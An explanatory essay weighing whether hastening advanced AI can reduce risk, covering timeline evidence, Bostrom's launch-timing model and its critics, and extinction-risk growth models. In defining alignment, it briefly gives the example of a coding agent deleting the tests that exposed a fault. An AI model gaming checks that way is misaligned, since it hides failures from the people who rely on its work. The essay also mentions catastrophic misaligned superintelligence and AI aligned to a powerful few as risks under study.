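# Whether hastening advanced AI can be a safety strategy, and how to plan for the failure of a single plan

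## What hastening means and why time is thought to be short

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), hastening means bringing about advanced AI, or a chosen kind of it, sooner than it would otherwise come. Many people who take the dangers of advanced AI seriously want to delay it, and some want to ban it. Others accept that the dangers are real but argue for speed on safety grounds, because waiting has dangers too. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a heart patient deciding whether to have a risky operation for a disease that is fatal without it.

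Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people can. One such system could keep a firm's accounts, draft its contracts and plan its next product about as well as the staff do. Superintelligence outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task. Leading models are already superhuman at mathematics, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). But Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

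Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behavior match what its makers or users intend. A small failure of alignment occurs when a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a faulty program and the agent deletes the tests that exposed the fault.

A timeline is the time from now until AGI or superintelligence exists. Takeoff is the period between roughly human-level AI and superintelligence, and it can be slow or fast whether the timeline is short or long. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post about a proposed agreement between the United States and China, describes both kinds of takeoff. Its author fears a fast takeoff, in which the world goes from basically normal to controlled by a superintelligence within a year or two. He hopes for a slow one, in which governments hold AI at the level of top human experts from the mid-2030s until about 2040.

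Background hazard, also called state risk, is the yearly risk people face while they wait for superintelligence, such as the chance that a given person dies of cancer or that a nuclear war breaks out. Transition risk is the one-off risk that the arrival of superintelligence ends in catastrophe, for example because the first such system is misaligned and kills everyone. A year of delay adds a year of background hazard, but it may lower the transition risk if researchers use the year to make AI safer.

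### Four kinds of hastening

People use the same word for four different acts, and a good argument for one of them can be an argument against another.

Hastening can mean trying to speed up all AI progress, with more chips, more money and fewer rules for every developer. Three arguments support this. The first is that people die while they wait for the medicine that superintelligence might bring. The second is that other threats to human survival continue in the meantime. The third is that a delay might build up a compute overhang, a stock of unused computing power that would let AI capabilities jump once the delay ended.

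Someone can instead try to speed up one careful developer, by working for it or investing in it, so that it reaches AGI before less careful rivals. The argument is that somebody will build AGI soon anyway and it matters who does. Overall AI progress may not change much if the careful developer draws its staff and money from its rivals, but it will accelerate if they respond by speeding up their own work.

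Differential development is the usual name for speeding up protective uses of AI, such as finding and repairing software flaws or designing vaccines, along with safety research, such as working out how to align more capable systems. People can support it without wanting AI in general to advance faster, and even if they want AGI to come later.

The remaining kind of hastening shortens a slowdown that governments or companies have already agreed on. Its supporters may well have fought for that slowdown. In the plan Astral Codex Ten describes, the United States and China share control of AI chips and cap AI capabilities, then raise the cap as fast as safety allows, because a slowdown that drags on could collapse. The course Bostrom prefers under many of his assumptions also partly fits this kind. He would move quickly to AGI and pause only briefly before full deployment, and he warns that a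 badly run pause could do more harm than good.

### The argument and its premises

Most of the safety arguments for hastening share a common form:

1. Time is limited.
2. A faster path lowers the total risk or loss.
3. No better slower path is available.
4. So people who care about safety should hasten AI.

"Time is limited" can mean at least three things. One is that harm continues for as long as we wait. Bostrom points out that 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, which would be a reason to want superintelligence sooner even if the political situation stayed the same for a century.

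Time can also be short because a favourable condition will end. Astral Codex Ten gives several reasons to expect this of an agreement between the United States and China. Arms treaties lapse. For example, the American-Russian START regime held for a few decades and ended in 2026, while the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. A country might also hide about 1.5% of its chips and build a dangerous AI with them, which the plan's designers expect to take more than a decade. And training needs less hardware over time, until a few scattered supercomputers are enough and inspectors can no longer find them. These are reasons to finish the work within a decade or two, but not to go at full speed now.

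"Time is short" can also mean that AGI will arrive soon whatever one does, because other people are building it. In that case, the time left to prepare is short. That is a reason to speed up protective work, and perhaps to help a careful developer, but a poor reason to speed up everything, since that would leave even less time to prepare. An argument that switches between these meanings can look much stronger than it is.

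Premise 2 requires comparing background hazard with transition risk, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose civilisation faces a background hazard of 0.5% a year, and launching superintelligence today would carry a transition risk of 20%. Launching today gives an 80% chance of survival. If civilisation waits ten years, it has about a 95% chance (0.995 to the tenth power) of surviving the wait, and must then survive the launch. Waiting is better only if safety work has by then cut the transition risk below about 16%. Cutting it to 10% would give an overall chance of 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86%, while cutting it to 18% would give about 78%. To establish premise 2, its defenders therefore need to estimate how fast safety work makes the launch safer as well as the background hazard. The rate of safety progress is much harder to estimate.

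The answer also depends on whose losses count. Bostrom adopts the person-affecting view, which judges outcomes by what happens to people who exist now, many of whom will die during a long delay. On the impersonal view, which also counts everyone who might exist later, extinction is a far larger loss, and the loss from a delay of some decades is comparatively small.

Premises 1 and 2 can both be true while the conclusion is false. Even if racing ahead is safer than stopping for fifty years, that is no reason to race if governments could agree on a ten-year slowdown, use it well and then continue. Much of the argument therefore depends on premise 3, which is largely a claim about politics. Astral Codex Ten reports the familiar reason for believing it, which is that if the United States slows down alone, China will continue its research and gain a dangerous advantage. But the post also gives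 reasons to think that China would accept a joint slowdown. China is behind, so an enforced tie would suit it, and it has its own worries about AI moving too fast. The plan's designers estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing AI chips.

Whether premise 3 is true also depends on who is making the decision. A president who could negotiate such an agreement has a slower path available, but a single company mostly does not, and its managers may reasonably conclude that they must either go fast or drop out. Believing the premise could also help make it true, because a government that is sure no agreement is possible will not try for one, which gives its rivals reason to think the same.

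Wanting AI sooner for profit or economic growth differs from wanting it sooner for safety, even where both lead to the same act. An investor who hopes for a quick return needs no view about total risk. If speed turned out to make catastrophe more likely, the safety reason to hurry would disappear, but the commercial reason would remain. Astral Codex Ten expects accelerationists, who favour fast technological progress in general, to object to any slowdown, and names the economist Tyler Cowen and the investor Marc Andreessen among the likely objectors. The post replies that even the slow path would bring triple-digit yearly growth in the 2030s and cancer cures by 2035. Those figures come from a scenario written as a wish list, so they deserve little confidence as forecasts, but they show that somebody can favour both a slowdown and very fast growth.

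### How much time is left

The late-2026 evidence bears mainly on the last meaning of "time is limited", that AGI will arrive soon whatever one does. Much of it comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, with length measured by how long skilled people take. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that it is doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

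Models do worse on tasks where success is a matter of judgment. According to Newsroom America, METR had models design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. This matters for timelines because choosing what to study next is a large part of research, and nobody can check that choice automatically.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time of AI time horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that a task's difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks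 that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold rises. This means that some of the older growth on METR's chart reflects a smaller gain in ability than later growth of the same size.

Another METR study alarmed forecasters more. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the AI developer Anthropic and concluded in early November that progress there was very roughly twice as fast as before, mostly because AI models were helping with the research. If AI speeds up the making of better AI, each improvement could speed up the next, which people call an intelligence explosion. But Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, as Mother Jones reports, so outsiders cannot judge how good the estimate is.

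Five days later, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, published new forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The forecasters estimate that AI accounts for a factor of 1.7 in the speed-up. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. This means, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that superintelligence, as defined above (AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks), will exist before 2028. Their simpler extrapolations put the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. A fuller model, which includes the extra speed from automating research, gave a median of February 2027 when they fitted it to the 1.7 figure alone.

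Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was under 4% even in the most aggressive version of the group's own model. Lifland and colleagues mostly ask what was wrong with the model, but a surprise of that size is also some reason to doubt the measurement, particularly since outsiders cannot check it. The group's forecasts had already moved once that year, when the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought its director Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028.

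The writer Ramez Naam dissents most sharply. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compares the benchmarks with records of real work inside AI companies and requires AI to succeed 80% of the time instead of 50%. By that standard, he finds, AI can handle research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Benchmark-based estimates are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. He adds that the length of task AI could handle at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would imply.

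Part of that gap comes from whose working time is measured. METR times generally skilled programmers, and Naam notes that an expert in the particular field might be as much as ten times faster, so the same work counts as a shorter task inside a company. The gap also shrinks at lower success rates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives an estimated 46% success rate in October on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, while METR's figure is 27 hours at 50% success. The experts' greater speed could account for this roughly tenfold difference.

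The OpenAI figures also show quick growth. In March, the agents succeeded on 23% of tasks that take two to four hours. By October, they succeeded on 35% of tasks twice as long. Naam's point about reliability still holds, though. An agent that fails half the time needs a person to catch the failures, and a research process that needs people at every step cannot move faster than they do. Mother Jones reports that on a measure similar to METR's, OpenAI found only a small rise in its overall rate of progress. According to the same article, few people expect disaster within months, even among those who fear AI most, and the consensus in that group is that the extreme risks are more likely a few years off.

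There is strong evidence that AI is improving fast on checkable tasks, but only weak evidence for any particular date. Even the shortest forecasts give little reason to speed up AI in general. Someone who expects superintelligence by the end of 2027 can bring it forward by about a year at most, which avoids about a year of background hazard but takes away months that safety researchers can hardly spare. Lifland and colleagues also forecast that time is short, but they think a slower path is still possible. They want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. If Naam is right, hastening could bring superintelligence forward by more years, but there would also be more years in which to arrange the slower path.

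## How many lives waiting costs: Bostrom's model of when to launch

The daily death rate Bostrom cites amounts to about 62 million deaths a year, and superintelligence might prevent many of them. He weighs those deaths against the risk of the transition to superintelligence and looks for the launch date that would give people alive today the longest remaining life on average.

Bostrom compares launching advanced AI to a heart operation. The patient will probably survive any given day without it, but the risk adds up over the months. A more skilful surgeon might become available later, which is a reason to wait, though not for too long. People who want to halt AI often compare it to Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers the surgery comparison because a roulette player who puts the gun down is safe, whereas nearly everyone now alive will die within a century if nothing changes.

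Bostrom keeps to the person-affecting view and leaves out what he calls arcane considerations, such as aliens or the possibility that the world is a simulation.

### Launching now or never

The simplest version of the model has two options, launching superintelligence today or never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly a worldwide life expectancy of 73 minus a median age of a little over 30. With it, Bostrom supposes, medicine holds everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. People whose risk of dying never rose above that would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch kills everyone with probability x and otherwise succeeds, it raises life expectancy when

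(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%.

The general formula allows for life getting better as well as longer. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch and m₁ the rate after a successful one, so that life expectancy is 1/m₀ or 1/m₁. Let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching then raises quality-adjusted life expectancy when

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

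If life after launch is twice as good, the limit rises from 97.1% to 98.6%. The length of life matters much more. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left instead of 40, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if all 60 years were also twice as good.

The calculation shows only that launching gives a higher average life expectancy than never launching if the risk is below 97%. It leaves out the option of launching later, when the risk may be lower. The limit therefore does not mean that a 97% risk is acceptable, as Bostrom had to clarify on LessWrong, an online forum with many readers who worry about AI, where he also posted the paper.

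### Choosing a date

To include that option, let p(T) be the transition risk if the launch takes place at time T. Expected remaining life is then

E(T) = (1 − e^(−m₀T)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀T) × (1 − p(T)) / m₁

The part before the plus sign counts the years people live before the launch. The rest counts the years after it, multiplied by the chance of still being alive at T and the chance that the launch goes well. Life expectancy is highest where waiting a moment longer neither helps nor hurts, which is where

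−p′(T) = m₀(1 − p(T)) − m₁

The left side is how fast safety work is reducing the transition risk. The right side is the loss from waiting. People die at the rate m₀, and each of them loses a chance of 1 − p at a very long life. The small m₁ term reduces this loss to account for the time that everyone else lives through while waiting.

If m₀ = 1/40, m₁ = 1/1,400 and the transition risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, safety work at first removes about 2.1 percentage points of risk a year. Delay does as much harm as adding about 1.9 points a year, so waiting is slightly better than launching. As the risk shrinks, safety work removes less of it each year. The two rates meet after 0.67 years, or about eight months, and the best policy is to launch then, with an 18.6% risk of killing everyone.

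The exact date means little because life expectancy hardly changes around its peak, so a small change in assumptions can move the date a lot. If 10% is a continuous rate, so that the risk after one year is 18.1% instead of 18.0%, the best wait drops to 0.3 years. An immediate launch gives a life expectancy of 1,120 years, and waiting eight months adds less than one year. Waiting five years would reduce life expectancy by about 27 years, or 2.4%, and would bring the transition risk below 12%.

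The table shows the best waiting times in Bostrom's model for several starting risks. The second column, derived from the same equation, gives the highest risk at which launching immediately is best.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is at | Start at 5% | Start at 20% | Start at 50% | Start at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | at once | at once | at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
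| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch. Suppose the starting risk is 50%. If it falls by 90% a year, researchers remove nearly all of it within two years, and there is little reason to wait longer. If it falls by 1% a year, waiting removes only half a percentage point of risk a year, while the lives lost in that year outweigh a reduction of a full point, so waiting is never worthwhile. The longest waits come when the starting risk is high and progress is slow but still fast enough for the reduction in risk to outweigh the lives lost.

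In this version of the model, the rule is to launch once the risk reaches a fixed level, 18.6% in the example, and anyone who repeats the calculation later gets the same level. A commenter on LessWrong was therefore mistaken to worry that the model would put off the launch forever because there will always be people with 40 years left to live. Bostrom does fear endless postponement, but for a political reason. Leaders are seldom very old or very sick, so each new group may have personal reasons to wait.

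A more serious problem is that the death rate is too high at first. At 1/40 a year, 2.5% of the population would die annually, or about 200 million out of 8 billion people. The real figure is 62 million, or roughly 0.8%. Most people die old, so a population with an average of 40 years left loses few people at first and many later. A constant rate moves a large share of those deaths forward. Using 0.8% lengthens the best wait in the example from eight months to about 11 years, or somewhat less after allowing for the aging of today's population. This correction doesn't depend on giving any weight to future generations. Bostrom's other results use the same constant rate, so they probably overstate the harm of short waits. For waits of many decades, they understate it.

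### Impatience, better lives and fear of losing

Many people care less about distant years than about near ones. If each year counts 3% less than the year before, 1,400 years of life are worth about 33 years at full value, and 40 years are worth about 18. The limit in the now-or-never case falls from 97% to about 44%. The best wait in the running example (a 20% risk falling by a tenth each year) grows from eight months to 2.6 years.

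Better lives after the launch favour an earlier launch. If those years are twice as good as present ones, an immediate launch is best again in the example, even with discounting. But this effect is limited, because people must survive the launch to enjoy what follows. With the same discounting and rate of safety progress, even an infinitely good future would not justify an immediate launch at a risk above about 34%. Bostrom notes that when the improvement is large enough, discounting favours launching sooner rather than later, because impatient people want the better life soon.

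Risk aversion favours waiting. Few people would flip a coin to either double their remaining years or die, even though the expected number of years is the same as if they didn't flip. Bostrom models this by making each extra year of life worth less than the one before, using a curve fitted to studies in health economics. The best wait in the example becomes 1.1 years. With a starting risk of 50%, the best wait rises from 6.7 years to 8.4.

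Bostrom discusses fairness without putting numbers on it. Old, sick and poor people have less to lose from a gamble, and many of them cannot wait for better odds. A prioritarian, who gives extra weight to benefits for the worse-off, should therefore want an earlier launch than someone who weighs everyone equally. On another view of fairness, a life is complete at about 70 and later years add little. The young then have the most to lose and the old gain almost nothing, which supports a much later launch. Bostrom rejects this view. He thinks people undervalue old age because of the illness and loneliness that now come with it. He also cites a 1998 study by Tsevat and colleagues in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

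### Hurrying to AGI, then pausing

In the model so far, people can launch whenever they like and safety improves at a steady pace. Neither is realistic, so Bostrom splits the wait into the time until AGI exists and a deliberate pause between then and full deployment. Until AGI exists, researchers can only study weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once they have it, they can test the system itself, change it, and use it to help with the work. He therefore expects safety to improve quickly just after AGI arrives, then more slowly as researchers solve the easier problems.

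Bostrom assumes that the risk falls by 5% or 10% a year before AGI. Once AGI exists, it falls much faster at first, at a yearly rate of 70% for 0.3 years and 25% for another year. The rate is then 5% or 10% for five years, and 2% after that. The first 1.3 years of the pause remove almost half the remaining risk. At 5% a year, the same reduction would take nearly 13 years of work before AGI.

The best pause is usually short. If AGI is five years away and safety progress is 5% a year until then, the best pause is about nine months when a launch today would carry a 20% risk, 1.3 years at 50%, and five years at 95%. Many of the best pauses in Bostrom's results last exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, which is when he assumed safety progress would slow. So the results are not independent evidence about how long a pause should be. They show that if there is a burst of safety progress, it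 is worth pausing for most of it.

Bostrom also considers a decision-maker who can bring AGI forward, and this version of the model gives an argument for hastening. In the same case, with a 50% risk, the best plan is to obtain AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years and then launch. He sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

By his figures, hurrying also adds risk. If AGI arrives on schedule in five years and developers then pause for 1.3 years, the launch carries about a 20% risk of ending humanity. If they get AGI at once and pause for the same time, everyone gains the benefits five years earlier, but the risk is about 26%. Part of the result comes from assuming that the burst is just as large however quickly AGI arrives. If the burst depends on tests, tools and trained people that take years to prepare, hurrying would shrink it.

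### Whether only existing people should count

Many of the critics on LessWrong object to the choice of whom to count. One, who posts as habryka, compares it to advising someone who wants to avoid death and does not mind killing others to do so. He adds that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have staked everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity might well have died out as a result.

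Bostrom replied that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or that it is the one he "would all-things-considered endorse". He thinks it may deserve some votes in a "moral parliament", a way of handling moral uncertainty that gives each plausible view some weight. He also thinks it is useful to work out what each view implies. He argued that governments act more as if they serve their present citizens than all possible future people, since they spend far more on amenities for the living than on nuclear waste or climate change.

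Habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from not minding extinction as long as everyone alive has a happy life first. He thinks almost any politician would call worldwide infertility a catastrophe. Opponents in the same discussion pointed to falling birth rates and to a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people asked directly did not consider human extinction uniquely bad. One opponent added that if every possible future person counts fully, the 8 billion people now alive make almost no difference to the total.

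That last point is a reasonable objection to the impersonal view in its pure form, but a compromise changes the result. Another commenter reran Bostrom's basic model on the assumption that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. In the commenter's example, the wait rose from eight months to 11 years, which would lower the transition risk to about 6%, and people could still expect to live more than 1,000 years. Across all the cases, no immediate launches remained, and every launch date moved back by at least four years. A case for speed is a weak basis for policy if it disappears when people are willing to give up a tenth of a very long life expectancy for their descendants.

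The same commenter imagined an offer to give 3% of people 1,400 years of life by killing the other 97%. This would have the same effect on average life expectancy as a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone, yet most people would find the offer monstrous. Anyone who cares even slightly about the future should think the launch is worse, because the offer would at least leave survivors who can have children. Bostrom replied that actively killing people may differ morally from letting technology advance, and that the offer would also produce very unequal outcomes. Those are fair differences, but they do not explain why a gamble that could leave no survivors should be easier to accept.

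### What people want, and whether anyone asked them

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected on LessWrong that even people alive today want more than a long and pleasant life, because they also want their children to do well and the world to carry on. Bostrom agreed, but he thinks concern for family roughly cancels out, since grandparents would wait for the sake of their grandchildren while younger people would hurry for the sake of their parents. The wish for humanity to survive does not cancel out this way, and he set it aside for a separate study of extinction risk, which he says he may never write.

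In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish statistician Olle Haggstrom, who counts Bostrom among the strongest influences on his thinking about AI, treats consent as the main issue. A heart patient agrees to surgery, but launching a superintelligence would affect everyone at once, including people who had not agreed to it. Haggstrom would not require everyone's agreement, since that would amount to a ban, but he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent first. He finds it shockingly elitist that Bostrom's paper does not discuss this. He also expects that ordinary people would reject even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in return for a thousand-year life. He offers no survey to support this, and the answer might depend a lot on the respondent's age and health.

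When Kulveit made a similar complaint, Bostrom answered that one can study the consequences of a choice without deciding who should make it, just as a doctor can explain the odds and leave the decision to the patient. He thinks the people who decide will probably not be the most legitimate ones, so it is worth knowing which choice to encourage. This is a good defence of doing the calculation, but it does not give a company that likes the result any right to act on it.

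The critics also expect people to misuse the paper. Haggstrom calls its restriction to existing people a "deniability clause", saying it lets Bostrom publish a case for speed and then disown it under criticism. He dreads the paper reaching policymakers. Habryka points out that Bostrom concludes that surgery is the right comparison without repeating that this depends on a particular moral view. Bostrom conceded that readers may well quote him loosely. The paper does state that its analysis does not by itself support any policy, because nobody controls the launch date and attempts to change it have other effects.

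### Long life, a burst of safety and the power to pause

The person-affecting view supports hurrying only if several claims about the world are also true. One is that superintelligence would make lives very long. If it added only 20 years of life, the best wait in the running example would be nearly 11 years.

Unequal access to the treatments matters most for the people left out. If half the population received them, average life expectancy after a successful launch would still be about 720 years, and the now-or-never limit on acceptable risk would be 94%. The other half would face the same risk of death but gain no extra years. LessWrong user cousin_it raised the possibility that powerful people would align the AI to themselves and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. The model contains no outcome worse than death, and adding one would lower the risk worth taking.

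Medicine might also lengthen lives without superintelligence, so fewer people would die during a delay. Bostrom tested an extreme case, in which death rates drop to 1 in 1,400 as soon as AGI exists but before anyone deploys it. If AGI were available today with a 50% risk, the best pause would grow from 1.3 years to 6.3. A commenter complained that Bostrom admits such a breakthrough could change his conclusions considerably but never estimates how likely it is. Bostrom replied that longevity research has been slow so far, and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he takes as another reason to place any pause as late as possible. He added that if people became safe from both early death and civilisational collapse, the person-affecting view would favour much slower AI development.

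The burst of safety progress is plausible, since a system that exists is easier to test. But the system available for testing during the pause may differ from the one that later creates the danger. According to Reed's summary of a June 2026 interview, Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, thinks AI companies' alignment plans might work but sees no compelling evidence that they will keep working through the step from human-level AI to superintelligence. If methods that work on AGI fail at that step, a year spent perfecting them would remove much less risk than Bostrom assumes in his model.

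Finally, somebody has to be able to pause. Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer spends its lead on extra precautions and ends the pause when a rival catches up. This needs no new regulator and cannot turn into a permanent ban. But he says it is unclear who is ahead, and that any lead is only a few months. By his numbers, a 3.6-month pause would remove about 30% of the risk. Getting the following year of safety progress would require rivals to pause too, through a government order or an international agreement.

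Bostrom lists many ways efforts to pause could go wrong. A pause that comes too early may discredit later ones, an exemption for national security may move the work into the military, and a temporary ban may become permanent. A commenter objected that several of these items merely describe failed pauses, which don't make going faster any safer. The list also poses a problem for the advice to hurry, because most of its dangers apply as much to a late, government-imposed pause as to an early one.

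The case for reaching AGI quickly is much weaker if developers can't pause before launching it. Suppose the starting risk is 50%, safety work removes 5% of it a year, and competition forces developers to launch AGI as soon as they have it. In Bostrom's basic model, the best time for AGI to arrive would then be nearly nine years from now.

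## Whether faster progress lowers the total risk of extinction

Bostrom's case for hurrying counts the years that people alive today might gain. In an earlier paper, *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he counted everyone who might ever live and argued against putting speed first. He supposed that humanity could one day settle the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. It has about 10 trillion stars, and if each supported 10 billion people, every second of delay would lose more than 10 trillion potential lives.

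Galaxies last for billions of years, so delaying progress by a few decades wastes a tiny share of what they offer, while extinction loses all of it. Bostrom estimates that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. He concludes that utilitarians should minimise existential risk, meaning the risk of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. He makes an exception for the person-affecting view, on which speed matters too.

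This reasoning would favour speed if faster progress made extinction less likely, so it is not an argument for going slowly. Bostrom's exchange rate between delay and risk also depends on civilisation becoming almost perfectly safe at some point. If a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction continued forever, humanity could expect to last about 1,000 years, and cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of only about ten years.

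### When to launch if only survival counts

Let d be the yearly risk of extinction from everything except the launch of superintelligence, and let p(T) be the transition risk at time T, as before. Suppose that a successful launch ends all other extinction risks. The chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is then

W(T) = e^(−dT) × (1 − p(T))

Waiting a moment longer shrinks the first factor at the rate d and raises the second at the rate −p′/(1 − p). The best time to launch is when the two rates are equal:

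−p′(T) / (1 − p(T)) = d

Bostrom credits this minimal model to Binder (2021). It differs from Bostrom's own model mainly in that only extinction counts as a loss. Ordinary deaths don't count because humanity survives them.

With a transition risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's basic model gave a best wait of eight months. The survival rule gives a much longer wait of 29 years if the annual extinction risk while waiting, d, is 0.1%, and about eight years if d is 1%.

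| Yearly extinction risk (d) | Best wait | Transition risk at launch | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 94 years | 0.001% | 99.99% |
| 0.01% | 51 years | 0.09% | 99.4% |
| 0.1% | 29 years | 0.9% | 96% |
| 1% | 8 years | 8.7% | 84% |
| 3% | none | 20% | 80% |

The top row is roughly the risk from natural causes. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of 1 in 10,000 per century for all natural causes together and 1 in a million for asteroids. The forum post *muddling along is more likely than dystopia* quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman as saying that we either make AGI go well "or we wait for the asteroid to hit". If asteroids were the only other danger, the rule would imply waiting nearly 140 years.

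The answer therefore depends almost entirely on the dangers people create, and the historical record is little help in estimating those. Nuclear weapons have existed for about 80 years. If they and other human-made dangers had carried a 1% risk of extinction in each of those years, humanity would still have had a 45% chance of surviving, so its survival cannot rule out a risk that high. The same post quotes the writer Scott Alexander as estimating a more than 50% chance that, without AI, the next century leaves us "dead or careening towards Venezuela". A 50% chance of extinction alone would make d about 0.7% and the best wait 11 years. His estimate also includes economic collapse, so it implies a lower d and a longer wait.

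Misjudging d in either direction lowers the chance of survival. Someone who believes d is 0.1% and waits 29 years has only a 74% chance of survival if d is actually 1%, which is worse than launching at once. Someone who believes d is 1% and waits eight years has a 91% chance if d is actually 0.1%, when 96% was possible. A person who thinks the two values are equally likely, and expects to learn nothing more, should wait about 14 years.

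The left side of the equation is uncertain too. Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much protection safety research provides. McAleese guesses that each year of alignment work removes about one percentage point from a risk that he put at 50% in 2022, and concludes that hastening makes sense only if other dangers exceed about 1% a year. Under the survival rule the threshold is 2%, because a catastrophe during the wait removes only a 50% chance of surviving the launch. Still, some waiting is easy to justify if the risk from other dangers is small. When that risk is 0.1% a year and the transition risk is 20%, waiting beats an immediate launch as long as safety work reduces the transition risk by more than 0.4% of its current level each year.

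Individual governments may weigh the risks differently. A government that sees a 1% chance each year of being destroyed in a war would launch advanced AI once the transition risk fell to 8.7%, even if humanity as a whole would do better to wait until the risk was below 1%. A new safety technique that cut the risk from 10% to 8% could lead that government to launch decades earlier than is best for humanity.

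### Getting through the dangerous years faster

Binder's model concerns the launch of one system. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, examine faster progress in technology generally. They start with state risk, or background hazard. For example, an era in which people can engineer viruses but cannot yet stop them is dangerous for as long as it lasts. If the yearly risk is 0.2%, the era adds 0.1 to the total hazard if it lasts 50 years, but only 0.05 if society gets through it in 25.

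The general version adds up the hazard over levels of technology instead of over years. Let δ(A) be the yearly risk at technology level A and s(A) the speed at which technology passes that level. Then

X = ∫ δ(A) / s(A) dA

where X is the total hazard and the chance of never having a catastrophe is e^(−X). Going faster raises s and lowers X, even if it brings a more dangerous period forward and so makes the next few years riskier. There is one exception. If the yearly risk never falls far enough, X is infinite and catastrophe is certain at the old speed. A temporary acceleration then makes no difference. Stopping for good is the worst choice in this model, because any constant yearly risk, however small, eventually leads to catastrophe.

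The result requires everything that affects safety to speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which danger grows with technology but protective policies improve only with time. In one version, where technology grows with the square root of time, the chance of long-run survival is about 14%. If technology grows faster than linearly with time, the chance is zero. Much of the dispute about AI is over which case is closer to the truth. Speed does little harm if alignment research advances automatically with AI capabilities, but it can lead to extinction if safety depends on years of human thought or on treaties that take years to negotiate.

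### Whether richer societies buy enough safety

Faster progress helps only if the world is on its way to becoming safe, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer an economic reason to expect that. As people get richer, another holiday matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they will give up more consumption for safety. The yearly risk in their model is

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

where A is now also the most that people could consume, x is the share of it they actually consume, and δ̄ sets the overall level of danger. Better technology raises the risk (α is positive), and giving up consumption lowers it. They assume that β is greater than α, which means that a society could make itself safer over time by holding its consumption steady and spending all further growth on safety.

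How much people will give up depends on γ, a measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same benefit, and when it is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. If γ is 1 or less, catastrophe is certain in the long run. If γ is above 1 and a planner makes the best choice at every point, the yearly risk rises at first and then falls fast enough for humanity to have a chance of lasting indefinitely. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, and have used it to explain why pollution worsens and then improves as countries grow richer.

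In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's worked example, γ is 1.5, and the yearly risk is 0.1% today and starts to fall in about 25 years. The chance of long-run survival is about 65%, and skipping ten years ahead raises it by only 0.7 percentage points. An extra 1.1% chance of an AI catastrophe from the jump would cancel that gain. By comparison, in the example used with Binder's rule, launching superintelligence now instead of in ten years raises the transition risk from 7% to 20%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose the 0.1% to match an often-cited figure that the economist Nicholas Stern used in 2007, so it is not new evidence about d.

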